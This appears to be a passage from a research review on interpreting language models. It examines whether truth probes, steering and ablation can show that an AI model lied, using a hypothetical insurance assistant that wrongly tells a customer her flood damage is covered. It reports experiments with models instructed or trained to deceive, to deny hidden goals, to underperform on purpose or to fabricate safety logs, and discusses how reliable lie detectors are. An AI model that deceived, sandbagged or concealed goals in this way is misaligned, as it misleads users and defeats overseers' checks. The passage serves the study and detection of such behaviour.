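According to Jayabahu, the most important limitation of the positive result is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit may therefore be reading a retained copy of the input rather than anything the model worked out. The probes trained on both kinds of trial already read the bit perfectly at layer 4. Adding their direction to the final model's activations also changed almost none of its answers to rivals.

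To test for copying, he made the model infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but the prompt doesn't state this. In a version of Gemma instructed to deceive rivals, the probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. This delay is evidence that the model computed the bit. Probes trained on two of the four question templates also scored 0.93–0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. But none of the models in these experiments both inferred the bit and deceived rivals reliably, so nobody has yet shown the main result with an inferred fact.

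The flood case has the same difficulty, because the exclusion is in the assistant's instructions. If a probe reads "not covered" just before the "Yes", attention may have just copied the clause forward. That would still help the customer, because the information would have reached the position that produced the answer.

But she alleges that the assistant represented its own answer as false, which requires it to have related the answer to the clause. A clerk can remember the words of an exclusion and fail to notice that he is contradicting them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* acknowledges a similar limit, since its method needs a model that actively evaluates whether the input is true, and it is unclear when models do this.

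An expert could copy the queue experiment by rewriting the policy to cover water damage only when the water escapes from a pipe or appliance inside the home, without mentioning floods. If a probe trained on other policies reads "not covered" when the customer asks about a river bursting its banks, the assistant has probably worked out that the new wording excludes floods. This would only be evidence about what the assistant can do, because the original conversation used the original clause.

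### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Researchers have often found probes more accurate than the model's own answers, and some took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations. They compared the accuracy of linear probes and the models' own answers on three datasets, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that were already old. On a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the difference was much smaller, 61.8% against 62.5%.

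If the models had been lying, there should have been many questions on which the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Such cases were rare in two of the datasets. They were more common among the true and false claims, but the probe also made more errors there. Usually either the model or the probe was unsure. Sometimes the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe's probability was near 50%. In other cases the model and the probe did well on different questions, and a weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons.

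The probe also had an unfair advantage because it had trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on the claims, but lost by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions.

Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, training fits a probe to the labels, whether or not the model treats the matching answer as true.

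The probe's confidence therefore matters in the flood case. If the probe put the chance of "not covered" at 55% while the assistant confidently answered "Yes", a muddled reading of the policy would explain the answer better than a lie would.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a much wider gap, again without asking any model to deceive. Its prompts describe situations that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and then ask a question that the description answers. On 80 such items, a linear probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, while the models themselves answered correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least 30 points worse than the real probe, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

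Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was asked. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, was right on 26.3% of the items when asked whether one thing caused another, and on 98.8% when asked to choose between options A and B. The information could reach the output, but the ordinary question didn't elicit it. The flood assistant might similarly say "Yes" because home insurance usually covers damage to the home, even though the exclusion can be decoded from its activations. Asking it to choose between "A: covered" and "B: not covered" would be an easy way to check.

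Ding and Zhang's probe labels partly coincided with the format of the question, so they rely on a stricter set of items to show that causal direction is decodable. On those items, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B was always right, but so were the model's own answers, which leaves no gap in accuracy between them. Probes trained on one phrasing and tested on others averaged only 67% accuracy.

### How good are current lie probes?

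A lie probe classifies a model's replies as lies or honest answers, rather than statements as true or false. The strongest recent results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probe distinguished a lying denial from an honest one when two models denied having the same hidden goal. They trained their probes on replies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, as the flood answer does. To score a reply, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's response, and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

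These probes also worked on lies that no reader could identify from the conversation. Across eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, above 0.8 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to underperform at maths. AUROC for that model rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal. On politically sensitive questions, the probes separated false answers by Chinese models from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest.

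This is good evidence that a model's activations often contain information about whether its reply is false, in a form that carries over to new kinds of lie. In many of these models, the information also appears to reach the output when the model is asked the question about truthfulness. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the model's own logits for "Yes" and "No" after that question, and the logits did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

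A follow-up question can't show that the information was available before the reply. The model processes its own reply before it reaches the question, and might detect the contradiction only at that point. So the customer still needs a reading taken before the model answered "Yes".

Other recent tests are less encouraging. *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested two kinds of probe and a detector based on output probabilities. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, was 0.81–0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie. Guessing would score 0.50. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since done much better on seven of the Institute's models trained to lie, using more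 varied training data and probes that read many layers and tokens. Even so, such figures can be fragile. *Did you lie?* found that an influential 2025 study had set its cut-off incorrectly, and correcting the mistake lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of cases with the cut-off set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with it set to flag 1%. On data unlike their training sets, the five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.57–0.72 and caught at most 7.5% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

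The *AgentDecept* probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts written by another, Google's Gemini. Whatever the probe detected must therefore have been in the transcripts. A probe like that could flag the flood conversation because the reply visibly contradicts the policy, and everyone already knows about that contradiction.

A useful probe also has to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. The honest replies in most of these tests are true, so a low false-alarm rate on them doesn't show how often a probe would flag a mistake. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing this. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions a model always answered the same way. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer, and labelled a reply deceptive if it departed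 from the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Their best probes scored close to 1 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. Repeating this experiment with insurance policies, including some that the assistant consistently misreads, would show much better how far to trust a reading of "false" on the disputed answer.

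## What does steering along a truth direction prove?

Suppose a well-tested probe reads "not covered" just before the disputed "Yes". The insurer could accept the reading and reply that the answer didn't depend on it. To test that reply, an expert has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. The simplest way is steering, which adds a multiple of a truth direction to the activation:

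h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the direction and α is the dose. A positive dose pushes the activation towards "true" (here, "covered"), and a negative dose pushes it towards "false".

Two common choices for the direction are a probe's weights and the difference of means, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The two directions can differ quite a lot even when both separate true from false well.

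A dose of 5 or 40 means little by itself, because activations differ in length (the square root of the sum of their squared numbers). Jayabahu instructed a version of Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals about a secret bit, and found that the median length of its activations rose from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. If d has length 1, a dose of 40 is 48% of the median length at layer 8 but 5% at layer 40. Jayabahu therefore reports each dose as a fraction of the median length. Other researchers scale the dose to the natural gap, so that a dose of 1 moves the average false statement to where the average true one lies along the direction. This scale is more useful for the flood case, because it compares the dose with the difference that real policies make.

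### Ruling out a mere disturbance

Any large enough change to an activation alters what a model writes, so experimenters need controls. They usually add random directions of the same length. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with a motive to lie but no instruction to. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting a worker's injury would bring heavy fines. In the scenarios where the model had made something up, Luikham then steered it away from deception. One direction turned 96.6% of the replies honest and another turned 86.2%. Six random directions turned an average of 35% honest, perhaps partly because some replies would have changed on a rerun. Without this control, an experimenter would have credited the two deception directions with the whole effect.

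Random directions are a weak control, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever the later layers respond to. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ten directions built from pairs of irrelevant words alongside 100 random ones.

The experimenter should also steer both ways, because opposite steering should have opposite effects if the direction itself matters. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B while it read role-play transcripts in which the assistant was honest. They then measured how strongly the model judged the assistant to be deceptive, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full difference between honest and deceptive transcripts. Steering by +2 along one direction scored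 0.35, but steering by −2 scored 0.12 instead of a negative number, so part of the effect probably came from disturbing the model's activations at all.

Finally, the experimenter should try several doses and read the output. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to make a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lie by adding the average difference between its activations when lying and when honest. Steering worked on all eight test facts by a loose criterion, which only required the correct word to disappear. But the replies were incoherent, with substitutions such as "Harmony" for "Mercury" and "Snowfall" for "Everest". When Nyoma required a specific and plausible false answer, steering worked on none of the eight at any layer or dose. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying didn't restore any of the true answers.

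Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is readable but not steerable. Eight facts are too few to show this, because a method that worked a quarter of the time would still fail on all eight about one time in ten. The direction also came from role-play prompts, so it may have encoded fiction as much as lying. Steering towards honesty did have a modest effect in another of Nyoma's experiments, which used a version of GPT-2 trained to lie after a trigger. The number of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10 out of 20, averaged over three runs.

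Automatic scoring can hide damage to the text. Luikham used a judge model to score replies from 0 to 100. Steering strongly away from omission along one direction raised the omission score from 49.7 to 75.4, while the coherence score fell from 100 to 56. The higher omission score doesn't show that the model became more secretive, because garbled replies also leave out facts.

### Evidence that truth directions move answers

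The best-known positive result is in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave LLaMA-13B several Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then had it predict the label of another, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'." They derived the truth direction from statements on a different subject, which countries cities are in. They added this direction to the model's activations at the end of each false translation, in layers 7 to 13, and subtracted it at the end of each true one.

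They measured the effect with a formula that Bajwa and Poesio later adopted. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements,

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 1 means the model labels steered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The best direction scored 0.95 on false statements. It scored 1.41 on true statements, where the formula is reversed to measure the shift toward "FALSE". Steering true statements changed the model's average prediction from 77% "TRUE" to 92% "FALSE". A direction learned without negated statements had weaker effects, 0.72 on false statements and 1.28 on true ones.

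Marks and Tegmark also tried a direction that separated likely from unlikely text and had nothing to do with facts. They describe its effects as much smaller, but with the difference of means it scored 0.61 on false statements, nearly two-thirds of the best direction's effect, and 0.60 on true ones. Truth seems to have added to the effect, especially on true statements, but this is a much harder control than a random direction, and the truth directions beat it by a much narrower margin.

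In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered models while the models wrote their own answers, which is closer to the flood case. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers, added its direction at every token in layer 20 of Qwen2-7B, and tested the model on 617 held-out questions.

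| Dose | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| −5 | 61% |
| 0 | 56% |
| +5 | 52% |

Steering along the probe's direction lowered the error rate steadily across steering strengths, by 9.1 points in total. Random directions lowered it by 0.8 points, and directions perpendicular to the probe's lowered it by 0.3. Across six models, the effect of the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

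This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. But the effect is small, since the strongest steering towards truth still left more than half of the answers wrong. A direction that made the model more cautious might also have reduced errors, because a cautious answer is less likely to repeat a misconception.

Luikham found much larger effects. On the scenarios with no instruction to lie, the model's average fabrication score was 6.2 out of 100. Adding one direction raised it to 84.8, with coherence still at 97, while the six random directions gave scores between 3.9 and 7.3. But that direction came from comparing prompts with instructions to fabricate to prompts with instructions to be honest. Adding it may have worked like an instruction to lie, without changing how the model represented the facts.

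### The same push on every question

The main confound is that a steering experiment usually adds the same push to every trial. If the push favours one answer, it makes the model more honest when that answer is true and less honest when it is false. Jayabahu's steering results show this. With strong pushes at layer 24, his instructed model answered rivals as follows.

| Push | Truthful answers when the bit is 1 | Truthful answers when the bit is 0 |
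|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards 0 | 0% | 100% |
| None | 42% | 0% |
| Strongly towards 1 | 100% | 0% |

Pushing towards 1 made the model answer "1" whatever the truth was, but a researcher who tested only trials where the bit was 1 would think the push had made the model honest. In the flood case, a push towards "not covered" might change the assistant's "Yes" to a truthful "No", but it might also make the assistant tell a customer with flood cover that she has none.

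This pattern doesn't show that the model ignores its truth signal, because an honest model that reports the signal would also give false answers if an experimenter falsified it. Jayabahu therefore leaves the mechanism open.

However, his model was supposed to lie to rivals. If it composed each lie by reversing the bit, steering the signal for the bit towards 1 should have made it answer "0", but it answered "1". The steering therefore seems to have acted more on the answer than on the fact behind it, at least at these strengths.

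The confound also applies to Marks and Tegmark's result. In their task, "TRUE" is always the correct label for a true statement, so a model that treats a false statement as true gives the same output as one that has just become more likely to output "TRUE". A simple bias is less likely, though, because they learned the direction from statements with no labels attached and added it before the model reached the words "This statement is:".

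In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to stop Llama-3-8B from agreeing with whatever the user says by steering it along the difference between its average activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. Buchan tested both sides of each question. At baseline, the model agreed with users who said that cats are better than dogs and with users who said the reverse. Steering sharply reduced both kinds of agreement, but it also reduced agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model hardly ever agreed with those even before steering.

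Some researchers check for a bias towards "yes" by steering the model on unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model can notice concepts that experimenters add to its activations. The same additions didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found no general bias towards "yes", but the rate of "yes" rose sharply on absurd questions closer to the original one. An expert in the flood case should therefore also test closely related questions, such as whether the policy covers wear and tear.

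The expert could also word half of the questions as "Does my policy cover flood damage?" and half as "Does my policy exclude flood damage?" If the push merely favours the word "No", the model would answer "No" to both, but if it changes the represented fact, the model should answer "No" to one and "Yes" to the other. A change in the represented fact should also alter related answers sensibly, as in the umbrella example. The model might, for instance, recommend buying separate flood insurance.

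### Good readers can be weak levers

A direction that reads the truth well can steer answers less than one that reads it worse. Jayabahu compared two directions at layer 32 of his instructed model, measuring the share of truthful answers to rivals on trials where the bit was 1. The direction from a probe trained on both allies and rivals read the truth better, but across the range of doses it moved that share only between 37% and 52%. The direction from a probe trained on allies alone moved it between 16% and 93%. This would make sense if the ally-trained direction had partly picked up the answer the model was about to give, since pushing on that answer should have a strong effect.

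The result depends on the layer and the steering strength. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions were almost identical and steered equally well. At layer 40, they differed more than at any other layer he tested, but neither had much effect. In a Qwen model trained to deceive, steering along the direction that decoded better changed no answers at 1.09 times the median activation length, but at twice that strength it made 57% of answers truthful on trials where the bit was 1.

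A direction can decode the truth perfectly even if steering along it has no effect on the model's answer, as a small example shows. Let t be +1 if the policy covers floods and −1 if it excludes them, and let r be how strongly the conversation calls for reassurance. Suppose the activation is (t + r, r) and the logit for "Yes" is the sum of its two components, t + 2r. The model uses the truth, because changing t changes the logit.

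The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves t, so its direction is (1, −1). But steering along (1, −1) raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so the logit stays the same. If r is the same on average for both kinds of policy, the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction measures t less accurately because r interferes, but adding it raises the logit. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, tilts the direction away from the difference of means to cancel out other features.

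Bajwa and Poesio tested this by scoring each direction both as a detector and as a steering vector. For deception, logistic regression gave the best detector on unfamiliar data but, as a steering vector, barely moved the model's judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive. On transcripts like those in the regression's training data, its steering effect at a dose of +2 was 0.13, compared with 1.53 for the difference of means. The same pattern held for detecting high-stakes conversations, but for sycophancy, a difference of means was the best detector and a direction from a probe that learned which tokens to weight was the best steering vector.

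They also found that steering can change a model's judgement without changing its behaviour. When Llama wrote its own replies to unfamiliar deception prompts, steering moved a judge's deception score by at most 1.4 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Coherence fell much more at the highest steering strengths. In the flood case, steering might change whether the assistant calls its reply deceptive when asked, without changing the reply.

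Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated these perfectly from questions about real places. But when they steered with the difference of means, the model refused less often and invented more answers. They also built a second direction, nearly perpendicular to the difference of means, that separated real from invented places almost perfectly. Steering with it reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. So when steering along one direction fails, steering along another that carries the same information may still work.

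A direction that separates true from false statements across many subjects may still be poor for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) extracted some truth directions that worked across many domains and others that worked in only one. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. The general direction reduced the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 7%, while the specific directions raised it by about 5% on average. Both effects were too small to change many answers. An expert who wants to steer the flood assistant might therefore do better with a direction learned from insurance policies than with one learned from cities, arithmetic and fiction.

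### How much did the model's own signal do?

Steering can show that a model's later layers respond to changes along a direction at a particular place. It doesn't show how much the variation that occurs along that direction without steering affected the model's answers. That effect can be very different in size from the effect of steering.

Suppose activations for policies that cover floods and policies that exclude them differ by 0.5 units along the truth direction. Each unit towards "not covered" lowers the logit for "Yes" by 0.4, and the logit for "No" is always 0. In the disputed conversation, the exclusion shifted the signal by 0.5 units, which lowered the logit for "Yes" from 2.2 to 2 and the chance of "Yes" from 90% to 88%. The expert then adds a push of 5 units towards "not covered", which lowers the logit to 0 and the chance of "Yes" to 50%. This result makes the signal look more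 influential than it was in the conversation, because the push was ten times as large as the shift caused by the exclusion.

Large pushes can also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Marks and Tegmark scaled their direction to the natural gap between true and false statements, which should reduce this risk. However, they added it at each of seven layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total push may have been several times the gap by the last of those layers.

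Luikham's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. At the last token of the prompt, a linear probe predicted whether the model would deceive without instruction with a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely above chance. Yet directions taken from that position were the most effective for steering. One of them, from the scenarios without instructions, reduced the omission score from 49.7 to 14.0. Because the probe barely separated honest from deceptive runs at that position, the strong steering effect is little evidence of what made the model deceive in those runs.

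Cho and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction "participates in producing the output", but their steering experiment shows only that the output changes when someone pushes along that direction. For the customer, a similar result would show that the assistant's answer could have responded to a truth signal at that place. To learn how much the exclusion's own signal contributed, her expert should start with pushes no larger than the natural gap. If the answer barely moves at a dose of 1 and changes only at a dose of 10, the insurer can reasonably say that the signal had little influence on the "Yes".

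## What does removing a truth signal prove?

Steering adds a push of a size that the experimenter chooses. Ablation removes whatever signal the activation already contains, which makes it a more direct way to ask what the exclusion's own signal did. The usual method is projection. If d is a truth direction of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The weighted sum h·d measures how far the activation h extends along d, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation just before the disputed "Yes" is (−4, −2), then h·d is −2.4 − 1.6 = −4, which a probe classifies as "not covered". Subtracting −4 times d leaves h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). Now h′·d is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, so h′ has no component along d. If the later layers were using that signal, the chance of "Yes" should change.

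A reading of zero isn't always neutral, though. Suppose the readings along d are 2 when a policy excludes floods and 6 when it covers them. The neutral point is then 4, so changing a reading of 2 to 0 doubles its distance from neutral and strengthens the "not covered" signal the experimenter was trying to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that every ablation pushes the reading by some amount, which depends on the data unless the experimenter sets it. They avoid the problem by pairing each statement with one that differs only in the fact asserted, and measuring every change from the midpoint between the two readings.

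### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe and deleted its direction from the model's representations. One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same information along another direction. They therefore repeated these steps until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

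They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how often it still identified the right word in a sentence. It did so 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Right words afterwards | Right words after removing random directions |
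|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases begin | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe predicted where phrases begin much better than guessing, which would score 59%, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing parts of speech reduced it by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, so BERT was evidently using something that the part-of-speech probes had found. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because the test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 ruins the model.

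Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much. They gave BERT the correct labels for the information they had removed and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from some of its middle layers reduced its accuracy. It had apparently used the information earlier and no longer needed it by the end. Similarly, if an expert removes the flood signal from a late layer and sees no change, the model may have already used the signal in an earlier layer.

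### Complete and selective removal

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for interventions like these. A removal is complete if none of the target information remains, and selective if other information is unchanged. Incomplete removal can make a signal that the model uses look unused, and unselective removal can make an unused signal look used, as in Harding's example of the sentence with a missing verb.

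To measure completeness, Canby and colleagues train separate probes on examples that played no part in designing the intervention. For a property with two values, the score for a removal is

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability that the separate probe gives to one of the values after the removal. A probe left at 50% gives a score of 1. If it still gives "not covered" a probability of 90%, the score is 0.2. Selectivity is scored in a similar way, from how little the probes' readings of other properties change.

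Researchers tested whether interventions could change BERT's information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The repeated removal used in amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Another method used the same kind of probes but switched each activation from singular to plural or the reverse. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on grammar tasks with Llama-3-8B.

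Canby and colleagues suspect that the idea of removal itself is flawed. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so an activation without that information matches no real input, and the probes were never trained on one like it. A score of 0.33 may therefore overstate how much information remained. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 90% for every altered sentence, the removal would score only 0.2, even though the probe's output would be the same for singular and plural subjects. A better test is to train a new probe on the altered activations and check whether it can still distinguish singular from plural.

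The flood case is easier in one respect, because a policy can leave out any mention of floods. After removing the truth signal, an expert could check whether the assistant's activations resemble those it has when given a policy that doesn't mention floods.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe into parts and removed them separately. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly when asked whether each was true. Just before it answered, a truth direction in layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

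They divided this direction up with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of many features, few of them active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how active feature i is on the current input. The SAE had 16,384 features. A probe with weights w computes w·h, which is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over all the features, so the size of w·dᵢ shows how heavily the probe weights feature i. Tiwari and colleagues used this size for their first ranking of the features. For the second, they calculated how much a tiny change in each feature's activity would change the gap between the model's logits for "True" and "False".

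The two rankings had little in common. Of the top 100 features in each, 12 appeared in both, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of other lengths. This is still far more than chance, which would give less than one shared feature in 100.

They then removed groups of features by subtracting each feature's fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
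|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones (0.24 against 0.05) but flipped fewer answers. An expert who judged an ablation by how far it moved the probe's reading would have picked the features that mattered less to the model's answers.

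Some of this difference arose because the shared features were selected partly for their effect on the answer. The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The SAE's reconstruction also had an error of about 21%.

Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model did use something along that direction, even though the study's title could suggest that it ignored the signal the probe detected. The features with the largest probe weights are not necessarily the ones that matter. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, counting both weight and activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers.

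Removing more features didn't always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

Removing truth signals did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". These counts exaggerate the imbalance because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. The removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

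Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. With only two possible answers, every flip either corrects an answer or makes it wrong, so these figures imply that 74 flips made the answer wrong and 16 made it right. At least 70 of those 74 were on true statements that the model had correctly called "True" despite being told to answer falsely, and the ablation made it give the false answer instead.

Tiwari and colleagues explain this by saying the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them tilts the answer towards "False". This is hard to reconcile with a model that lies by reversing a truth signal, because weaker evidence that a statement is true should then make the lie "False" less likely. The features may have pushed more directly towards the word "True", as seemed to happen when Jayabahu steered his instructed model.

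An expert who removed the flood signal and saw "Yes" become "No" would therefore need to check, as with steering, whether customers who do have flood cover are now told "No" as well.

### Removing the false answer instead

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared two removals in Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, plus some code. The prompts contained false claims about 25 facts, worded in five ways. The model usually corrected a claim when the prompt stated it and asked for the truth. But when the prompt took the claim for granted and asked about something else, such as how many people live in "London, capital of France", the model went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods.

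Davide and Collovà could still detect the correct word in the later layers for 25 wrong answers across the five wordings. Their method converts an intermediate activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. For each of these answers, they removed one direction throughout layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again.

Removing the direction for the false word corrected the model's answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made it worse in 3. Removing a random direction corrected none.

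They also trained a probe to tell true premises from false ones, using 640 prompts about other facts. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers and changed the output in only 3 cases. They conclude that a concept can be decodable without controlling what the model says.

The conclusion is right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The probe's accuracy peaked at 77% in layer 10 but was only about 61% in the layers where they removed its direction, so those layers may have contained little of the signal to begin with.

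The test also looked for the wrong effect. A signal that a premise is false ought to help the model correct that premise. In these 25 cases the model had already failed to correct it, and removing the signal should not make it start. A better test would remove the signal on prompts where the model had corrected the falsehood, and check whether it stopped doing so. Davide and Collovà ran a test of this kind for words. On 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, removing the direction for the correct word made the right answer disappear in 99 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction.

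The 11 corrections are more useful to someone in the customer's position. They show that the model could still produce the right answer in the same conversation once the wrong one was suppressed. If removing the direction for "covered" led the assistant to explain the exclusion, that would be good evidence that the correct answer had been available to it, but it wouldn't show that the exclusion had helped to produce the original "Yes".

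### When nothing changes

Suppose the insurer's expert removes the truth direction and the assistant still says "Yes". The removal may have failed, so this answer doesn't prove that the assistant wasn't using the signal.

Jayabahu documented a failure of this kind in the Gemma model he had trained to tell allies a secret bit and deceive rivals. After he removed the truth probe's direction, the model still told allies the truth every time. But a fresh probe trained on the altered activations could still read the bit perfectly, because the information also lay along other directions.

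He then removed two, four and eight directions by the same repeated method as Elazar and colleagues. After these removals, new probes scored 0.600, 0.591 and 0.608 at layer 32, and 0.939, 0.913 and 0.997 at layer 24. At layer 24, the bit was therefore more readable after removing eight directions than after removing four. Probes trained on shuffled labels could reach about 0.58 by chance, and every real score was above that. The model's answers to allies hardly changed. Jayabahu calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative" because some of the bit survived every removal.

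His game shows why this caution is needed. The bit varied at random, so the model must have used it somewhere to tell allies the truth so reliably. It would have been wrong to conclude from the unchanged answers that the model ignored the bit. Either enough of the bit survived the removal, or the model had already computed its answer by those layers.

A model can also recover a removed signal in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If an expert removed the flood assistant's representation of the exclusion only at the last position, attention in the next layer could easily copy it forward again from the clause. To prevent this, the expert would have to remove it at every later layer, or at the clause as well.

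Even completely removing a truth signal can leave the answer unchanged if other components compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer often increased another's effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of self-repair, enough to multiply the odds of the right answer over the competing answer by about 2.6.

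Self-repair can arise in two ways, with different consequences for the customer. One is a true backup. A clerk might answer a question from a paper copy of the policy, but would have looked it up on a computer if the paper had been missing. Taking away the paper wouldn't change his answer, even though he used it. If the assistant has a backup like this, its answer would be the same without the signal, and we would wrongly conclude that the signal didn't produce it.

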